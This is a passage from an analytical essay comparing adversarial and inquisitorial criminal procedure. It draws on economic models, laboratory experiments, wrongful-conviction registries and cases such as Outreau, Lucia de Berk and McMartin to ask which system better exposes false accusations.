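A criminal court cannot make much use of this. The presumption of innocence puts the burden on the prosecution even if the defendant knows far more, and an accused person in France has a right to silence. The table also shows a reason to keep the burden on the prosecution. All the errors in its most accurate row fall on defendants who are in the right, and in a criminal court those would be false convictions. With the burden on the prosecution, the investigator makes fewer errors than the contest, and neither convicts an innocent person. But that result depends on the assumption that nobody can fake proof.

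### When the parties can lie

Winand Emons and Claude Fluet dropped that assumption in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (2011). In their model, a court has to set the damages that a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both parties know the true amount, but the court knows only what such cases are worth on average. Testifying has a fixed cost. Exaggerating adds a cost that rises with the square of the exaggeration, because a bigger lie needs more documents and more expensive experts. Under adversarial procedure, each party decides whether to testify, while under inquisitorial procedure, the judge decides whether to hear neither party, one or both.

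In an invented example, with all amounts in thousands of euros, the court expects damages of 100, the true amount is 130, testifying costs 10, and exaggerating by z costs 0.01z².

If the parties decide for themselves whether to testify, only the plaintiff does. In the model, a party testifies only when the truth differs from the court's expectation, in that party's favour, by at least the fixed cost. Here, the plaintiff testifies if the true amount is 110 or more, and the defendant testifies if it is 90 or less. Between those figures, nobody testifies and the court awards 100. The plaintiff in the example claims about 162 and spends about 21 in all. The court knows how much a plaintiff in this position would exaggerate, so it awards 130.

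A judge who orders only the plaintiff to testify hears a claim of 180, subtracts 50 for exaggeration and also arrives at 130. If the judge orders both to testify, the plaintiff claims 155, the defendant admits to 105, and the average is again 130. Each party now exaggerates by 25 instead of 50, because its testimony counts for only half of the result and it gains less by lying. Hearing both costs 32.5, compared with 35 for hearing one, even though both parties pay the fixed cost of testifying. If that fixed cost were more than 12.5 per party, hearing one would be cheaper.

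The choice between procedures depends on how much the court cares about accuracy. Parties who decide for themselves whether to testify tend to speak up when the court's expectation is far from the truth, which is when their testimony is most useful, and stay silent when it would add little. Emons and Fluet find that this works best for a court that cares moderately about accuracy. A court that cares very little or a great deal does better with judge-led procedure, since the judge can refuse to hear anyone in the first case and insist on testimony every time in the second. If lying and testifying both take few resources, judge-led procedure can do better however much the court cares about accuracy, because the judge can make both sides testify, which restrains their exaggeration.

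A criminal court is presumably one that cares a great deal, which would favour the judge. But the model has a serious gap for this question, because its court never believes a lie. The court can always work out the truth from testimony, since it knows exactly what a witness would lose by lying and how much a rational liar would exaggerate. Narrative error occurs when a court discounts testimony by the wrong amount. The Outreau magistrates did not know how far to discount Badaoui's statements.

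The finding about joint testimony also applies only when the two witnesses want opposite things. The accusers in Burgaud's group confrontations were all on the same side, so they had no reason to restrain one another's exaggeration.

### What cross-examination adds

Adversarial procedure has its own method for dealing with a dishonest witness, which is cross-examination. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) point out in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* that until recently there was hardly any theory of how it works. They start from a set-up like Shin's, in which parties can withhold evidence but not forge it, and add questioning by the opposing lawyer, who wants the witness to look dishonest whether or not the witness is.

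Their main result is that, for given evidence, cross-examination alone doesn't change the number of errors, only who suffers from them. Suppose that 100 plaintiffs each have evidence good enough to win, but 30 of them are in the wrong and have hidden a document that would prove it. Without cross-examination, the court finds for all 100 and makes 30 errors. With it, the defendants' lawyers choose the questions that will discredit as many plaintiffs as possible, say 25 of the 30 dishonest ones and 25 of the 70 honest ones. A discredited plaintiff is now as likely to be dishonest as honest, which does not satisfy the burden of proof, so all 50 lose. The court still makes 30 errors, because 25 honest plaintiffs lose and 5 dishonest ones win.

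Cross-examination also discourages both sides from looking for evidence. A plaintiff is less likely to win with the evidence they find, and a defendant can attack the plaintiff's evidence instead of looking for their own. Once this effect is included, cross-examination makes decisions worse.

The lawyer who called the witness can try to repair the damage by asking further questions, which is called re-examination. In the example, suppose this restores the credibility of 20 honest plaintiffs and 5 dishonest ones. Then 5 honest plaintiffs lose and 10 dishonest ones win, so the errors fall from 30 to 15. Fluet and Lanzi show that cross-examination and re-examination together extract as much information as possible from the witness, though the discouraging effect remains and could outweigh the gain. The court's own questions can take the place of re-examination.

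Even without re-examination, a criminal defendant may welcome the shift in errors, because the defence's cross-examination of a prosecution witness turns some would-be false convictions into wrongful acquittals. The criminal standard of proof makes this shift much larger. Suppose that 95 of 100 defendants are guilty and that the court convicts only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. It would convict all 100, five of them wrongly. A very skilful cross-examiner could discredit the evidence against all five innocent defendants and 45 of the guilty ones. The court would then be only 90 per cent sure about those 50 and would acquit them. False convictions would fall from 5 to 0, but total errors would rise from 5 to 45. The same skill works against an innocent defendant when the prosecutor cross-examines an alibi witness.

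### A fact that only one side knows

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues tested the two procedures directly in the laboratory, as reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2010), which first appeared in 2000. Two parties disputed a sum of money in front of a "referee". One, "Mr. Right", deserved to win. The other, "Mr. Wrong", knew a hidden fact that would discredit his own case.

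Under the adversarial rules, the parties controlled the whole inquiry and the referee only made the decision. Under the inquisitorial rules, the referee controlled both the inquiry and the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. This second version is closer to real inquisitorial procedure than the tavern-brawl experiment, whose "nonadversary" judges asked no questions. The researchers measured how often the hidden fact came out and how accurate the decisions were.

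The experiment also varied what Mr. Right knew about the hidden fact. He knew nothing about it in the "private" condition and had a clue to it in the "correlated" condition.

Suppose a woman falsely claims to have seen a man commit a crime. She was in another town that day. If the man has no idea where she was, her whereabouts are private information. His lawyer can cross-examine her, but has no better idea than anyone else what to ask. If the man has heard that her cousin got married in the other town at about that time, he has a correlated clue. His lawyer can then ask about the wedding, look for photographs and find the guests.

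When information was private, inquisitorial procedure was better than adversarial procedure at bringing out the hidden fact and led to more accurate decisions. Adversarial procedure did better on both measures when there was a correlated clue.

The likely explanation is that an opponent's main advantage, motive, is of little use when he does not know where to look. Without a clue, a referee who can question both parties freely has a better chance of stumbling on the fact. Once the opponent has a clue, he knows where to look and has a strong reason to keep looking, whereas the referee may not realise that the clue matters.

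Real defendants can be in both positions at once. An innocent defendant knows where he was and may know which records would show it, as Alain Marécaux did when his lawyer asked for his work diaries. The diaries were a correlated clue, and a procedure that let the defence follow it up would have been better for him. But an innocent defendant probably doesn't know why a witness is lying or who committed the crime.

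The result also suggests that rules about sharing information matter as much as the choice of procedure. Giving the defence the prosecution's evidence can turn a private fact into a correlated one, because a lawyer who reads an odd remark in a police note knows what to ask next. Burgaud did the reverse when he moved the imaginary murder into a separate case.

The experiment used disputes over a sum of money, in which the experimenters had planted a hidden fact and the referee knew nothing about the case beforehand. It can show that the better procedure depends on how knowledge is distributed, but not how often each distribution occurs in criminal cases.

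### When the fact stays hidden

Sometimes no procedure brings the fact out and the court has to decide anyway. *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (Block and Parker, 2004) reanalyzes part of the same data, looking only at these cases. When one party knew more than the other, the inquisitorial decision makers were more accurate than the adversarial ones. If Shin was right, the adversarial ones should have done better, because they could infer something from the better-informed party's silence.

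*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people did not follow the chain of inference in Shin's model, which seems to explain the result. Those who had listened to a contest were also more inclined to divide the money equally. Hearing two opposed accounts and no decisive fact may make a compromise feel fair, even when one side deserves everything.

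This weakens the theoretical case for party-led trials. In Shin's model, they do better because the court draws the right conclusion from a party's silence, and a court that splits the difference loses that advantage. A criminal court can't find someone partly guilty, but it can compromise by convicting on a lesser charge, and a plea bargain is often a similar compromise, so an innocent person can be harmed by either. The evidence is thin, however, since both findings come from the same experiment.

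In a newer laboratory study of the costs of civil lawsuits, participants played plaintiffs and defendants, and the defendants could take care to avoid harming someone. Both sides could spend money to win in court. In the inquisitorial version, participants spent less and settled less often, and careful defendants won more often. But the researchers represented the judge's involvement as a head start for whichever party was in the right. Because they assumed that an active judge leans towards the truth, the study is no evidence that one does.

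### What the models leave out

Kobayashi and Froeb's investigator averages everything he finds, and Emons and Fluet's judge has no theory of the case to defend, but Rassin's Dutch judges looked mainly for evidence of guilt once they had convicted someone. The ten witnesses can give a rough idea of how much error such a habit can cause. Suppose their estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour, and a judge who already suspects the man disregards the three shortest. The other seven average about 38 minutes when the truth is 30. That 8-minute error is larger than the typical error of either method in the uniform case, and hearing more witnesses would not remove it if the judge kept disregarding the shortest three in ten.

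The contest also becomes less accurate if one side is poor. Suppose the prosecution can interview all ten witnesses but the defence can afford to interview only one, picked at random. The midpoint then averages about 42 minutes, which is worse than the biased judge's 38. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, included unequal wealth in a model of criminal trials. They found that adversarial procedure always delivers a given level of justice at a lower social cost. Inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation. Under adversarial procedure, the amount of investigation depends mainly on what the defendant can afford, which can produce large inequalities.

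Public money for the defence would reduce that problem without changing the procedure. More money would do less to correct a judge's bias, because the judge would mostly spend it looking for more of the same kind of evidence.

Most of these models assume that a fact has a fixed meaning once it comes out, so a court that sees the hidden document knows who is right. This is their most serious limitation in dealing with false stories. In the Julie Jensen case, the jurors had the letter and the e-mails, and the difficulty was deciding which story they supported.

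*Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) comes closest to addressing this question. In its model, both parties accept the same evidence, each offers an explanation of it, and the court chooses between the two. A party that moves its explanation further from the most likely one is less likely to win, but gains more if it does. A prosecutor who charges murder instead of manslaughter takes this gamble. When the court cannot tell perfectly which explanation fits better, its decisions are biased, compared with an inquisitorial benchmark, towards the party with the less likely and more extreme explanation.

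This court makes honest mistakes about likelihood but, unlike the jurors in Pennington and Hastie's experiment, doesn't favour an explanation because it makes a good story. A real court would probably lean even more towards the extreme explanation when it is also the neater one, as an organised abuse ring was neater than a few adults and a suggestible accuser.

Froeb and colleagues find that the bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows. That is reassuring for many disputes, but the new evidence has to include facts that help tell a true story from a false one. The Outreau file grew for two years, but much of the new material was further accusations from people who had already made some, and one would expect those whether or not the ring existed.

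## What known wrongful convictions show about the two systems

Outside laboratories and models, any comparison of the two procedures has to rely on mistakes that came to light. To expose a mistake, somebody needs a motive to uncover it, money to investigate it and a legal route for reopening the case. Countries differ in all three, for reasons that have little to do with how well their courts detect false stories.

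### Why the counts cannot be compared

As a rough formula,

known cases = convictions × share that are false × share of false convictions uncovered

Suppose two countries each convict 10,000 people of serious crimes. In the first, 1 per cent of the convictions are false and a fifth of those come to light, which makes 20 known cases. In the second, 3 per cent are false but only one in fifty of those comes to light, which makes 6. Known cases alone would make the second country look more than three times as safe, even though it convicts three times as many innocent people.

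Several groups of researchers now count known wrongful convictions. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) sets out the records of the United States, England and Wales, and the Netherlands. Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers founded a registry for continental Europe and Ireland in 2024 and describe it in *European exonerations* (2026). Studies of single countries include *Wrongful convictions in Spain* (Sánchez, Blanco-Velasco and colleagues, 2025), *Unveiling Wrongful Convictions Between the U.S. and Italy* (Lupária and Greco) and *Convicting the Innocent in Belgium* (De Beuf and Otgaar, 2026).

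| Place | Known cases | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,797 since 1989 | People whom a court, prosecutor or governor cleared after new evidence of innocence |
| England and Wales | 420 since 1970 | Convictions overturned because of factual doubt about guilt |
| Twenty European countries | 144 since 1970, including Germany 33, Italy 18, the Netherlands 15, Spain 11 and France 10 | Final convictions later overturned, found through public sources |
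| Spain | 243 from 1996 to 2022 | Successful Supreme Court appeals by people claiming innocence |
| Italy | 153 from 1991 to 2018 | Wrongful convictions for which the state paid compensation |
| Belgium | 28 from 1830 to 1963 | Exonerations found in the official gazette and old newspapers |

Relative to population, England and Wales have about eight times as many known wrongful convictions as the Netherlands. This does not show that judge-led procedure is much safer, because the number of known cases also depends on where researchers look, even within one country. The European registry lists 11 cases for Spain, but a systematic search of Supreme Court judgments found 243, mostly for offences against property and public safety, which newspapers seldom cover. (A Spanish court that overturns a conviction does not rule on whether the person is innocent, so some of the 243 may be guilty.) Belgium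 has no entry in the registry, and Belgian lawyers and journalists have argued that the country has no wrongful convictions.

The count also depends on how each country corrects wrongful convictions. The European registry leaves out every conviction that a court overturned on an ordinary appeal, before it became final. All six false convictions at Saint-Omer in the Outreau affair were overturned that way, so this rule keeps them out of the French total of ten. In the Netherlands, three new judges review the whole case if either side appeals, and the mistakes they correct do not appear in the figures. American appeal courts mostly check whether the trial followed the rules. Of the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA evidence cleared, only 28 had won any relief on appeal, according to Toglia and colleagues.

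The number of known wrongful convictions also depends on the money available to look for them. The United States has more than 60 innocence organisations, which have helped clear about 850 people, and around 110 prosecutors' offices have a unit that re-examines old convictions. England and Wales have the Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body that can send a conviction back to the appeal courts, and its referrals led to 260 of the 420 known cases. In the European registry, an official review body played a part in 12 of 144 cases.

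A single scandal can also change a country's total of known wrongful convictions. The Post Office affair, in which British prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict people who ran local post offices, accounts for 97 of the 420 English and Welsh cases. In the United States, 105 people convicted of drug crimes were exonerated in 2022, 99 of them in Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant and his colleagues had planted drugs and weapons. The American total for 2025 was 97 by the following April, the lowest in any of the registry's annual reports since 2013, according to the extracts in *April 14* (Levy, 2026), but that doesn't show that American juries had improved.

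Estimates of the true rate of wrongful conviction do not allow a reliable comparison of the two systems. Toglia and colleagues cite estimates of 1 to 5 per cent for American capital cases and about 11 per cent in some other settings. For Germany, a federal judge has suggested that more than a quarter of all convictions for serious crimes are wrong, but he offered no statistics, and a former president of his court criticised his method. Jago Russell, who wrote the closing chapter of a recent international volume on murder and wrongful conviction, thinks that known cases are a small fraction of the total in most countries. The Justice Gap's *Global study of miscarriages of justice highlights 'myth of exceptionality'* reports his view that governments and judges have reasons to keep the rest hidden, since a few isolated mistakes threaten public trust less than a pattern would.

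### What legal scholars infer

Comparative lawyers can learn little from the totals, so they have mostly studied how particular mistakes went undetected. The most developed account is Brants and Field's *Truth-finding, procedural traditions and cultural trust* (2016). They argue that each system rests on an assumption its lawyers no longer question, a point of "cultural trust". English lawyers trust that the defence will investigate. Dutch lawyers trust that officials have investigated impartially and put everything relevant in the case file. Where the assumption is false, the system's supposed strength becomes a weakness, and people who have built careers on it find this hard to see.

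The English assumption that the defence will investigate is often false. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers observed defence lawyers for a total of 198 weeks and saw only eighteen interviews with possible defence witnesses. Usually the lawyers waited for the prosecution's papers and asked the client to comment on them. This research is old and covered mostly routine cases, but Brants and Field find the same passivity in serious ones. Ivan Fergus, who was arrested after a false identification, named four alibi witnesses in his first interview. The police did not try to trace any of them in the six months before the trial, although prosecution lawyers asked seven times. The defence did not look for them either, and Fergus was convicted. Each side could assume that finding the witnesses was the other's job.

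Giving the defence the prosecution's material is a weaker remedy than the laboratory work on correlated clues might suggest. Police who suspected a man named Miller of murdering Lynette White in Cardiff had statements placing him in a pool hall twenty minutes after her death. The statements were among the unused papers open to the defence, but nobody saw what they meant, and he was convicted. Such papers can run to thousands of pages. Brants and Field describe an English legal aid scheme that paid solicitors by the number of pages, however long they spent reading them.

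Under Dutch case law, judges should assume that the file is complete unless a gap is obvious or the defence can prove one. A defence lawyer who cannot investigate independently will rarely be able to prove a gap. When Wagenaar, van Koppen and Crombag published their study of dubious convictions in the early 1990s, the Netherlands had officially acknowledged two wrongful convictions that century, and almost the entire legal profession dismissed the research. Brants and Field describe circular reasoning among Dutch lawyers, who trusted the system because it did not produce wrongful convictions and believed it did not produce them because it could be trusted.

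Grunewald (2014), in *Comparing Injustices*, is more favourable to judge-led procedure. He argues that German law protects the search for truth at every stage, including after the verdict, and is therefore better equipped than American law to filter out innocent people. He suggests that the known German errors may come largely from problems such as police tunnel vision, which he thinks are less closely tied to the system. This distinction is hard to maintain, because if the trial court works from a file compiled largely by the police, a one-sided police investigation affects the whole procedure. Grunewald leaves the question open until more is known about the cases, and accepts that no system can claim to be superior.

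Grunewald also cites Roach's *Wrongful Convictions* (2010), which compares themes from the two traditions, to support his claims that many causes of wrongful conviction lie in human behaviour and so occur everywhere, and that inquisitorial systems may be particularly prone to tunnel vision. But he also counts tunnel vision among the leading causes of wrongful convictions in the United States, so its presence in a case does little to show which procedure is worse.

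Italy should be a useful test because a 1988 reform gave it party-led trials but left judges some power to seek evidence. Lupária and Greco say one would expect such a hybrid to produce few wrongful convictions, but that the figures do not support this. Their count of 153 cases in 28 years can't settle the matter without something to compare it with. The number of unjust detentions is more revealing. Italy had about 27,500 over the same period, or roughly 180 for each recognised wrongful conviction. Most of these people were held in custody and later acquitted. Some were no doubt guilty, and others received compensation because there had been no proper grounds for holding them. Even so, the ratio suggests that a country can have few wrongful convictions on record and still lock up many innocent people on stories that later fail, as France did at Outreau.

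### Whether the same causes recur

Many comparative studies report that the same direct causes appear in both traditions. The registries seem to bear this out. These are the shares of known cases in which researchers recorded each factor, and a case can have several:

| Factor | United States | Europe | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| False confession | 13% | 35% | 47% |
| Perjury or false accusation | 65% | 33% | 27% |
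| Official misconduct | 62% | 17% | 0% |
| Misleading forensic evidence | 29% | 25% | 33% |
| Mistaken identification | 27% | 24% | 7% |

(The English registry sorts witness evidence differently. It records confession evidence in 18 per cent of cases, official misconduct in 28 per cent and misleading forensic evidence in 16 per cent.)

All five factors occur on both sides of the Atlantic. This overlap was partly to be expected, because the founders of the European registry took their list of factors from American research. They could not have discovered a distinctively continental cause by sorting cases into those five categories.

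The percentages differ a good deal. Procedure may explain some of the difference, since an inquisitorial system might lean harder on confessions, for instance, and an adversarial one on paid or pressured witnesses. The way the cases were collected may also explain some of it. Schneider and colleagues point out that all the founders of their registry specialise in false confessions, so they may have heard of more such cases. They also had to rely on press reports, court decisions and similar public sources, which seldom reveal misconduct by police or prosecutors. The Chicago drug cases explain little of the gap in official misconduct. Even if all of the 200 or so people involved were in the American registry, leaving them out would lower the share of cases with such misconduct only from 62 to about 60 per cent. The Dutch percentages come from 15 cases, so each case is worth almost 7 points.

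De Beuf and Otgaar raise the more basic problem that a factor common in wrongful convictions may be just as common in correct ones. To find out whether the factor contributes to wrongful convictions, researchers would have to compare them with correct convictions, or with cases in which an innocent person was charged and then cleared. No registry of exonerations contains such a comparison group.

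The most relevant figure for narrative error is probably the share of wrongful convictions in which no crime had occurred. In these cases somebody had mistaken an accident or a natural death for a crime, or believed an invented accusation, so the story itself was false, not just the choice of culprit. This was true of 39 of the 130 European cases that the researchers could classify (30 per cent) and 31 of the 97 exonerations in the United States in 2025 (32 per cent). The American cases include drug possession, which is rare in the European data, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. But the figures don't support the idea that one procedure is much better at detecting that no crime occurred.

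The categories also leave out the misinterpretation of ambiguous evidence. In 1995 an Italian court convicted a man named Massaro of murdering a young man. The only evidence was a recorded telephone call in which he seemed to tell his wife that he had a body. Maastricht University's *Innocent citizens behind bars all over Europe* says he was speaking dialect with a strong accent and talking about a piece of farm equipment. He spent more than twenty years in prison. Nobody had lied or confessed, but the listeners misunderstood the call because they expected to hear about a murder.

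### Three stories that judges believed

In 2000 an attacker killed one child and injured another in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam. The police suspected a passer-by who was a known paedophile. He confessed after long interrogation and soon withdrew it. He did not fit the surviving boy's description of the attacker, his DNA was not at the scene, and his known movements left him almost no time to commit the crime. Two courts still convicted him, rejecting the boy's evidence as not credible and accepting the prosecution's unlikely explanation of why somebody else's DNA was on the body.

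Evidence that could have exposed the false story existed before the trial. Scientists at the state forensic laboratory twice told the prosecutors that they seriously doubted the man's guilt, because the only DNA found on both the body and the weapon belonged to someone unknown. The scientists left their doubts out of their report, and the prosecutors told neither the court nor the defence. The police, supported by a child psychologist, also pressed the boy to say that he had made up his description. The people best placed to challenge the story were therefore a traumatised child and scientists whom the judges never questioned about their doubts. The story was finally disproved when another man confessed spontaneously and his DNA matched. A month after that confession, the Supreme Court refused to reopen the convicted man's case. He had spent four years in prison.

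A prosecutor in a party-led system can hide evidence too. Toglia and colleagues describe the case of Dennis, who was convicted of murder in Pennsylvania mainly on the testimony of three eyewitnesses. He said he had been on a bus at the time and had seen a woman he knew. She remembered seeing him, but later in the day. The prosecution had a receipt that supported his timing and did not disclose it. A federal appeal court ruled for him on that ground in 2016. Whether or not Dennis was guilty, his lawyer had every reason to attack the prosecution's account but lacked the receipt that would have helped.

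Lucia de Berk, a Dutch nurse, was sentenced to life imprisonment for murdering patients. Brants and Field think nobody did anything wrong in her case, which makes it a purer example of narrative error. The story began with suspicious colleagues and spread through the press, where cartoonists drew her as a witch. There was no direct evidence, and she never confessed. The first court relied on statistics. The appeal court rejected them but convicted her on other grounds. An expert the defence had asked for testified that he now believed someone had deliberately killed one of the children. De Berk had also written in her diary about a compulsion she had to stop. She said she meant reading tarot cards in the presence of dying patients, but the judges took it as support for murder. They then reasoned that since she had killed one child, she must have caused the other unexplained deaths too, so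 although the charges looked like many pieces of evidence, they all depended on the finding about a single death.

The academic Ton Derksen published a book on the case in 2006 and asked a new review commission to look at it. The Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008 on the basis of "new scientific insights", and another court acquitted her in 2010. Brants and Field point out that the insights were hardly new, because a leading expert on this kind of natural death had already written a book on the subject. But nobody with the necessary standing had put a different account of the deaths before the judges, and Dutch procedure gave the defence no automatic right to its own expert.

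The English case of Sally Clark counts against this apparently strong argument for party-led trials, because it shows that a defence expert's rival explanation helps only if the court takes it seriously. Clark, a solicitor, lost two baby sons, and in 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering them. Her own medical experts contested the prosecution's account in front of the jury. The jurors had also heard a prosecution expert put the chance of two such natural deaths in a family like hers at one in 73 million, a figure calculated by wrongly assuming the deaths were independent. The Court of Appeal freed her in 2003, after the discovery of laboratory results that a prosecution pathologist had not disclosed.

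The false story about the Bavarian farmer Rudolf Rupp started as village gossip. After Rupp vanished in October 2001, Grunewald writes, neighbours speculated that his unhappy family had buried him in the dung heap or fed him to the animals. More than two years later, the police questioned his wife, his two daughters and the elder daughter's fiancé, none of whom had an IQ above 70. All four confessed to a version of the gossip, with details of an ambush and a dismemberment. They withdrew their confessions once they had lawyers, but the court convicted them all.

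If the questioners all knew the rumour, four matching confessions show only that the suspects had a common prompt, as when Grenon and Delplanque went along with Badaoui at Outreau. A junk dealer later said that the police had threatened him into saying he had helped get rid of Rupp's car. All this came to light only through the recovery of the car, with the body intact inside, not through anyone in the courtroom, and even then a higher court had to order the retrial. The judges who eventually acquitted the family gave up the details of the story but kept its outline, saying they still believed that one or more family members had been involved in Rupp's death.

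In these cases the decisive push to overturn the conviction came from outside the trial. The same is true of many American exonerations, so this should not count against judge-led procedure alone. Outsiders have the advantage of being able to start from a particular rival account. In a Dutch programme called Project Reasonable Doubt, students re-examine closed cases. One concerned a man convicted of murdering his neighbour, largely because his DNA was under her fingernail. He said she had scratched him two weeks earlier and broken a gel nail, which she then repaired. Experts thought it unlikely that DNA would last that long. To test whether the repair could have sealed it in, the researchers put donor blood under the nails of four students and covered it with gel. Two weeks later they found the donor's DNA in six of eight samples.

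The result changes the weight of the evidence a great deal. Suppose the court had thought the DNA certain to be there if the man was guilty, and only 1 per cent likely if his account was true. The likelihood ratio would be 100 to 1 against him. If the DNA survives in six cases out of eight, it falls to

1 : 0.75 ≈ 1.3 : 1

and the DNA is almost useless as evidence of murder. Eight samples are few, and the experiment does not show that he is innocent.

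### Abuse rings under both procedures

Accusations of organised child abuse allow a closer comparison, because very similar stories came before both kinds of court. In the McMartin case in California, a mother's complaint in 1983 led therapists to interview hundreds of children who had attended one preschool, and prosecutors charged seven people. In Orkney in 1991, social workers and police took nine children from their homes after children from another family described ritual abuse. In Martensville, a small town in Saskatchewan, a complaint about a babysitting service grew into allegations of a satanic cult, and in 1992 the police charged several people, including police officers.

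| Case | Where the story failed | Convictions | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMartin | After the preliminary hearing for five defendants, at trial for two | None | Five years for one defendant, nearly two for his mother |
| Orkney | Before a judge had heard the evidence | None, and no adult stood trial | Nine children kept from home for about five weeks |
| Martensville | Mostly at trial, partly on appeal | Two people, one of whom an appeal court later cleared | Custodial sentences for both |
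| Outreau | At the first trial for seven defendants, at the second for six | Six, all overturned | Almost 26 years in total for twelve people |

In all four cases, adults had questioned children repeatedly and suggestively before any court was involved. The questioners, who included therapists, social workers and police officers, would have done much the same under either procedure. The story survived the investigation in every case, although Orkney's collapsed soon afterwards. The sheriff, a Scottish judge, threw out the case because he thought the authorities had handled it improperly, and the children flew home the same day. An appeal court later said he had been wrong, but the authorities did not start again. Orkney therefore shows the value of early scrutiny, but very little about how contesting the facts compares with judicial questioning, since neither took place.

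McMartin is the best counterpart to Outreau. The defence could cross-examine the accusers long before trial, at a preliminary hearing that lasted about a year and a half. The judge still sent all seven defendants for trial. But a new chief prosecutor, who had not brought the charges, read the results and dropped the case against five of them within days, calling the evidence "incredibly weak". At Outreau the accused had no comparable hearing and could not fully contest the case in public until more than three years after the inquiry opened. Cross-examination therefore exposed the weakness of the story earlier in California, at least to someone with no stake in it, but it did not get people out of custody sooner. Ray Buckey, the main defendant, spent five years in jail, longer than any of the people acquitted at Outreau.

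Not all party-led trials ended as McMartin did. In the 1980s, juries in Kern County, also in California, convicted dozens of people of belonging to abuse rings. Courts later overturned most of the convictions, some after the person had spent well over a decade in prison. Judge-led courts have also caught false stories. Schneider and colleagues list the Worms trials in Germany among the cases in which suggestive questioning gave children false memories. The court at Worms acquitted all the defendants after psychologists examined how the children's statements came about, whereas at Outreau the psychologists had vouched for the children. The quality of the expert evidence may have mattered more than who asked the questions.

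These comparisons all start from stories that turned out to be false, but a court does not know in advance which stories are false. In 2005, between the two Outreau trials, another French court tried a very similar accusation at Angers. It involved poor families, parents who abused their own children, and payments from other adults. The court convicted 62 people of crimes against 45 children, some of them babies. The inquiry had begun when a sixteen-year-old complained about a man already in prison for sexual offences. The police then looked into his brother, who had also been convicted of such offences. Neither fact proved that there was a ring, but both came from outside the accusers' accounts. A court that disbelieved all stories about abuse rings because of Outreau would have convicted fewer innocent people, but it would also have let the abusers at Angers go free.

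## Mixed designs that separate investigating from judging

A court needs somebody to test each story on its own facts if it is to reject the false one at Outreau and still accept the true one at Angers. The person who built the story is badly placed to test it. Rassin's judges asked for little evidence of innocence once they had convicted, and the Swedish prosecutors began to favour guilt once they had pressed charges. Many reformers therefore want one person to build the story and another to test it.

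Separating investigating from judging did not help on its own at Outreau, where several magistrates reviewed the investigating judge's work and let it stand. Whoever tests the investigator's story also needs a reason to look for another one and the means to investigate it.

### Who could do the testing

| Tester | Reason to look for another story | Means to find new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader of the same file, such as a custody judge | Weak, because someone else has supposedly looked already | Little or none |
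| Second investigator who starts again | Moderate, with no earlier decisions to defend | Full |
| Colleague who shares the decision | Moderate at first, weaker after each joint decision | Full |
| Opponent, such as a defence lawyer | Strong | Depends on money and legal powers |

To expose a false story, the tester has to think of the right rival account, be able to investigate it, and get the court to act on the result. The chance of success is roughly the product of the three. Suppose a defence lawyer thinks of the right account 60 per cent of the time, gets one inquiry in ten approved, and persuades the court half the time. The lawyer then exposes 3 per cent of false stories:

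0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03

If the lawyer can investigate without permission and succeeds eight times in ten, the figure rises to 24 per cent. A neutral official with full powers who thinks of the right account only one time in ten can succeed at most 10 per cent of the time. On these invented figures, giving powers to someone who already has a motive to investigate works better than adding another official.

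France 3's reporters weakened the accusation that the elder Daniel Legrand ran a sex shop in Ostend by looking for his name in the trade register and not finding it. A shop can have a hidden owner, so this did not prove him innocent, but it was an easy check that anyone could have made. A good test of each design is whether somebody would have made it early enough to spare him years in prison.

A second reader would not have caught the false story, because the custody judges and the investigation chamber could only assess what was in the file, and nobody had put the register in it.

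### What the Outreau commission chose

The deputies who investigated the affair considered abolishing the investigating judge. Mireille Delmas-Marty, a law professor who had chaired an earlier commission on criminal justice, still favoured this. In her scheme, the prosecutor would investigate, and a judge who took no part in the investigation would supervise it and protect people's liberties. The appeal judges could take a case away from the prosecutor. According to the Assemblée nationale report, the defence could produce its own evidence and require the police to look for evidence of innocence.

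With that last power in place, a police officer might well have checked the Ostend register. Legrand's lawyer had a reason to ask for this and would no longer have needed the consent of the judge who had built the case.

Philippe Houillon, who wrote the commission's report, rejected the scheme because he saw no reason why prosecutors and police would investigate more impartially than an investigating judge. In Germany, where prosecutors lead the inquiry, a court had acquitted 25 people in 1997 of raping 16 children, after some of the defendants had spent nearly two years in custody. He also argued that French investigating judges could not be looking only for guilt, since they had dropped 8,294 of the 34,839 cases they closed in 2003. This second argument is weaker, because a judge may drop a case when the evidence of guilt runs out, without ever having looked for evidence of innocence.

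Houillon also worried that poor defendants could not pay for their own investigations. Gilbert Thiel, an investigating judge, told the deputies about a baggage handler at Roissy airport whose relatives had falsely accused him of being a terrorist. Thiel doubted that the case would have ended as well if the defence had had to find the proof. The case is a fair example of an official inquiry exposing a false story. Delmas-Marty's scheme only partly addresses Thiel's concern, because a lawyer who can call on the police does not have to pay a private detective but still needs time to work out what to ask.

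There was also a constitutional difficulty. French prosecutors answer to the justice minister, and Houillon thought that nobody who answers to a minister should control every criminal investigation. Making prosecutors independent would have taken away the minister's power to set a single criminal policy for the country.

Houillon concluded that the problem was that the investigating judge worked alone. He proposed replacing the judge with a panel that would decide together on detention and at the other main stages of the inquiry. The panel could delegate the work between those stages, and would automatically review each detention after three months.

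### The panels that never sat

Parliament agreed to create the panels. The bill that deputies adopted in February 2007, *Projet de loi tendant à renforcer l'équilibre de la procédure pénale* (2007), opened with a chapter creating them and became law on 5 March. From 1 January 2010, three investigating judges were to handle each case, with one of them coordinating (Gondouin and Rouxel, *Les institutions juridictionnelles*, 2007).

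Whether such a panel would have checked the register depends on its rules. Suppose that each judge has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to make the check, independently of the others. If any one of them can order it, the chance that it happens is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

but if two of the three have to want it, the chance is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

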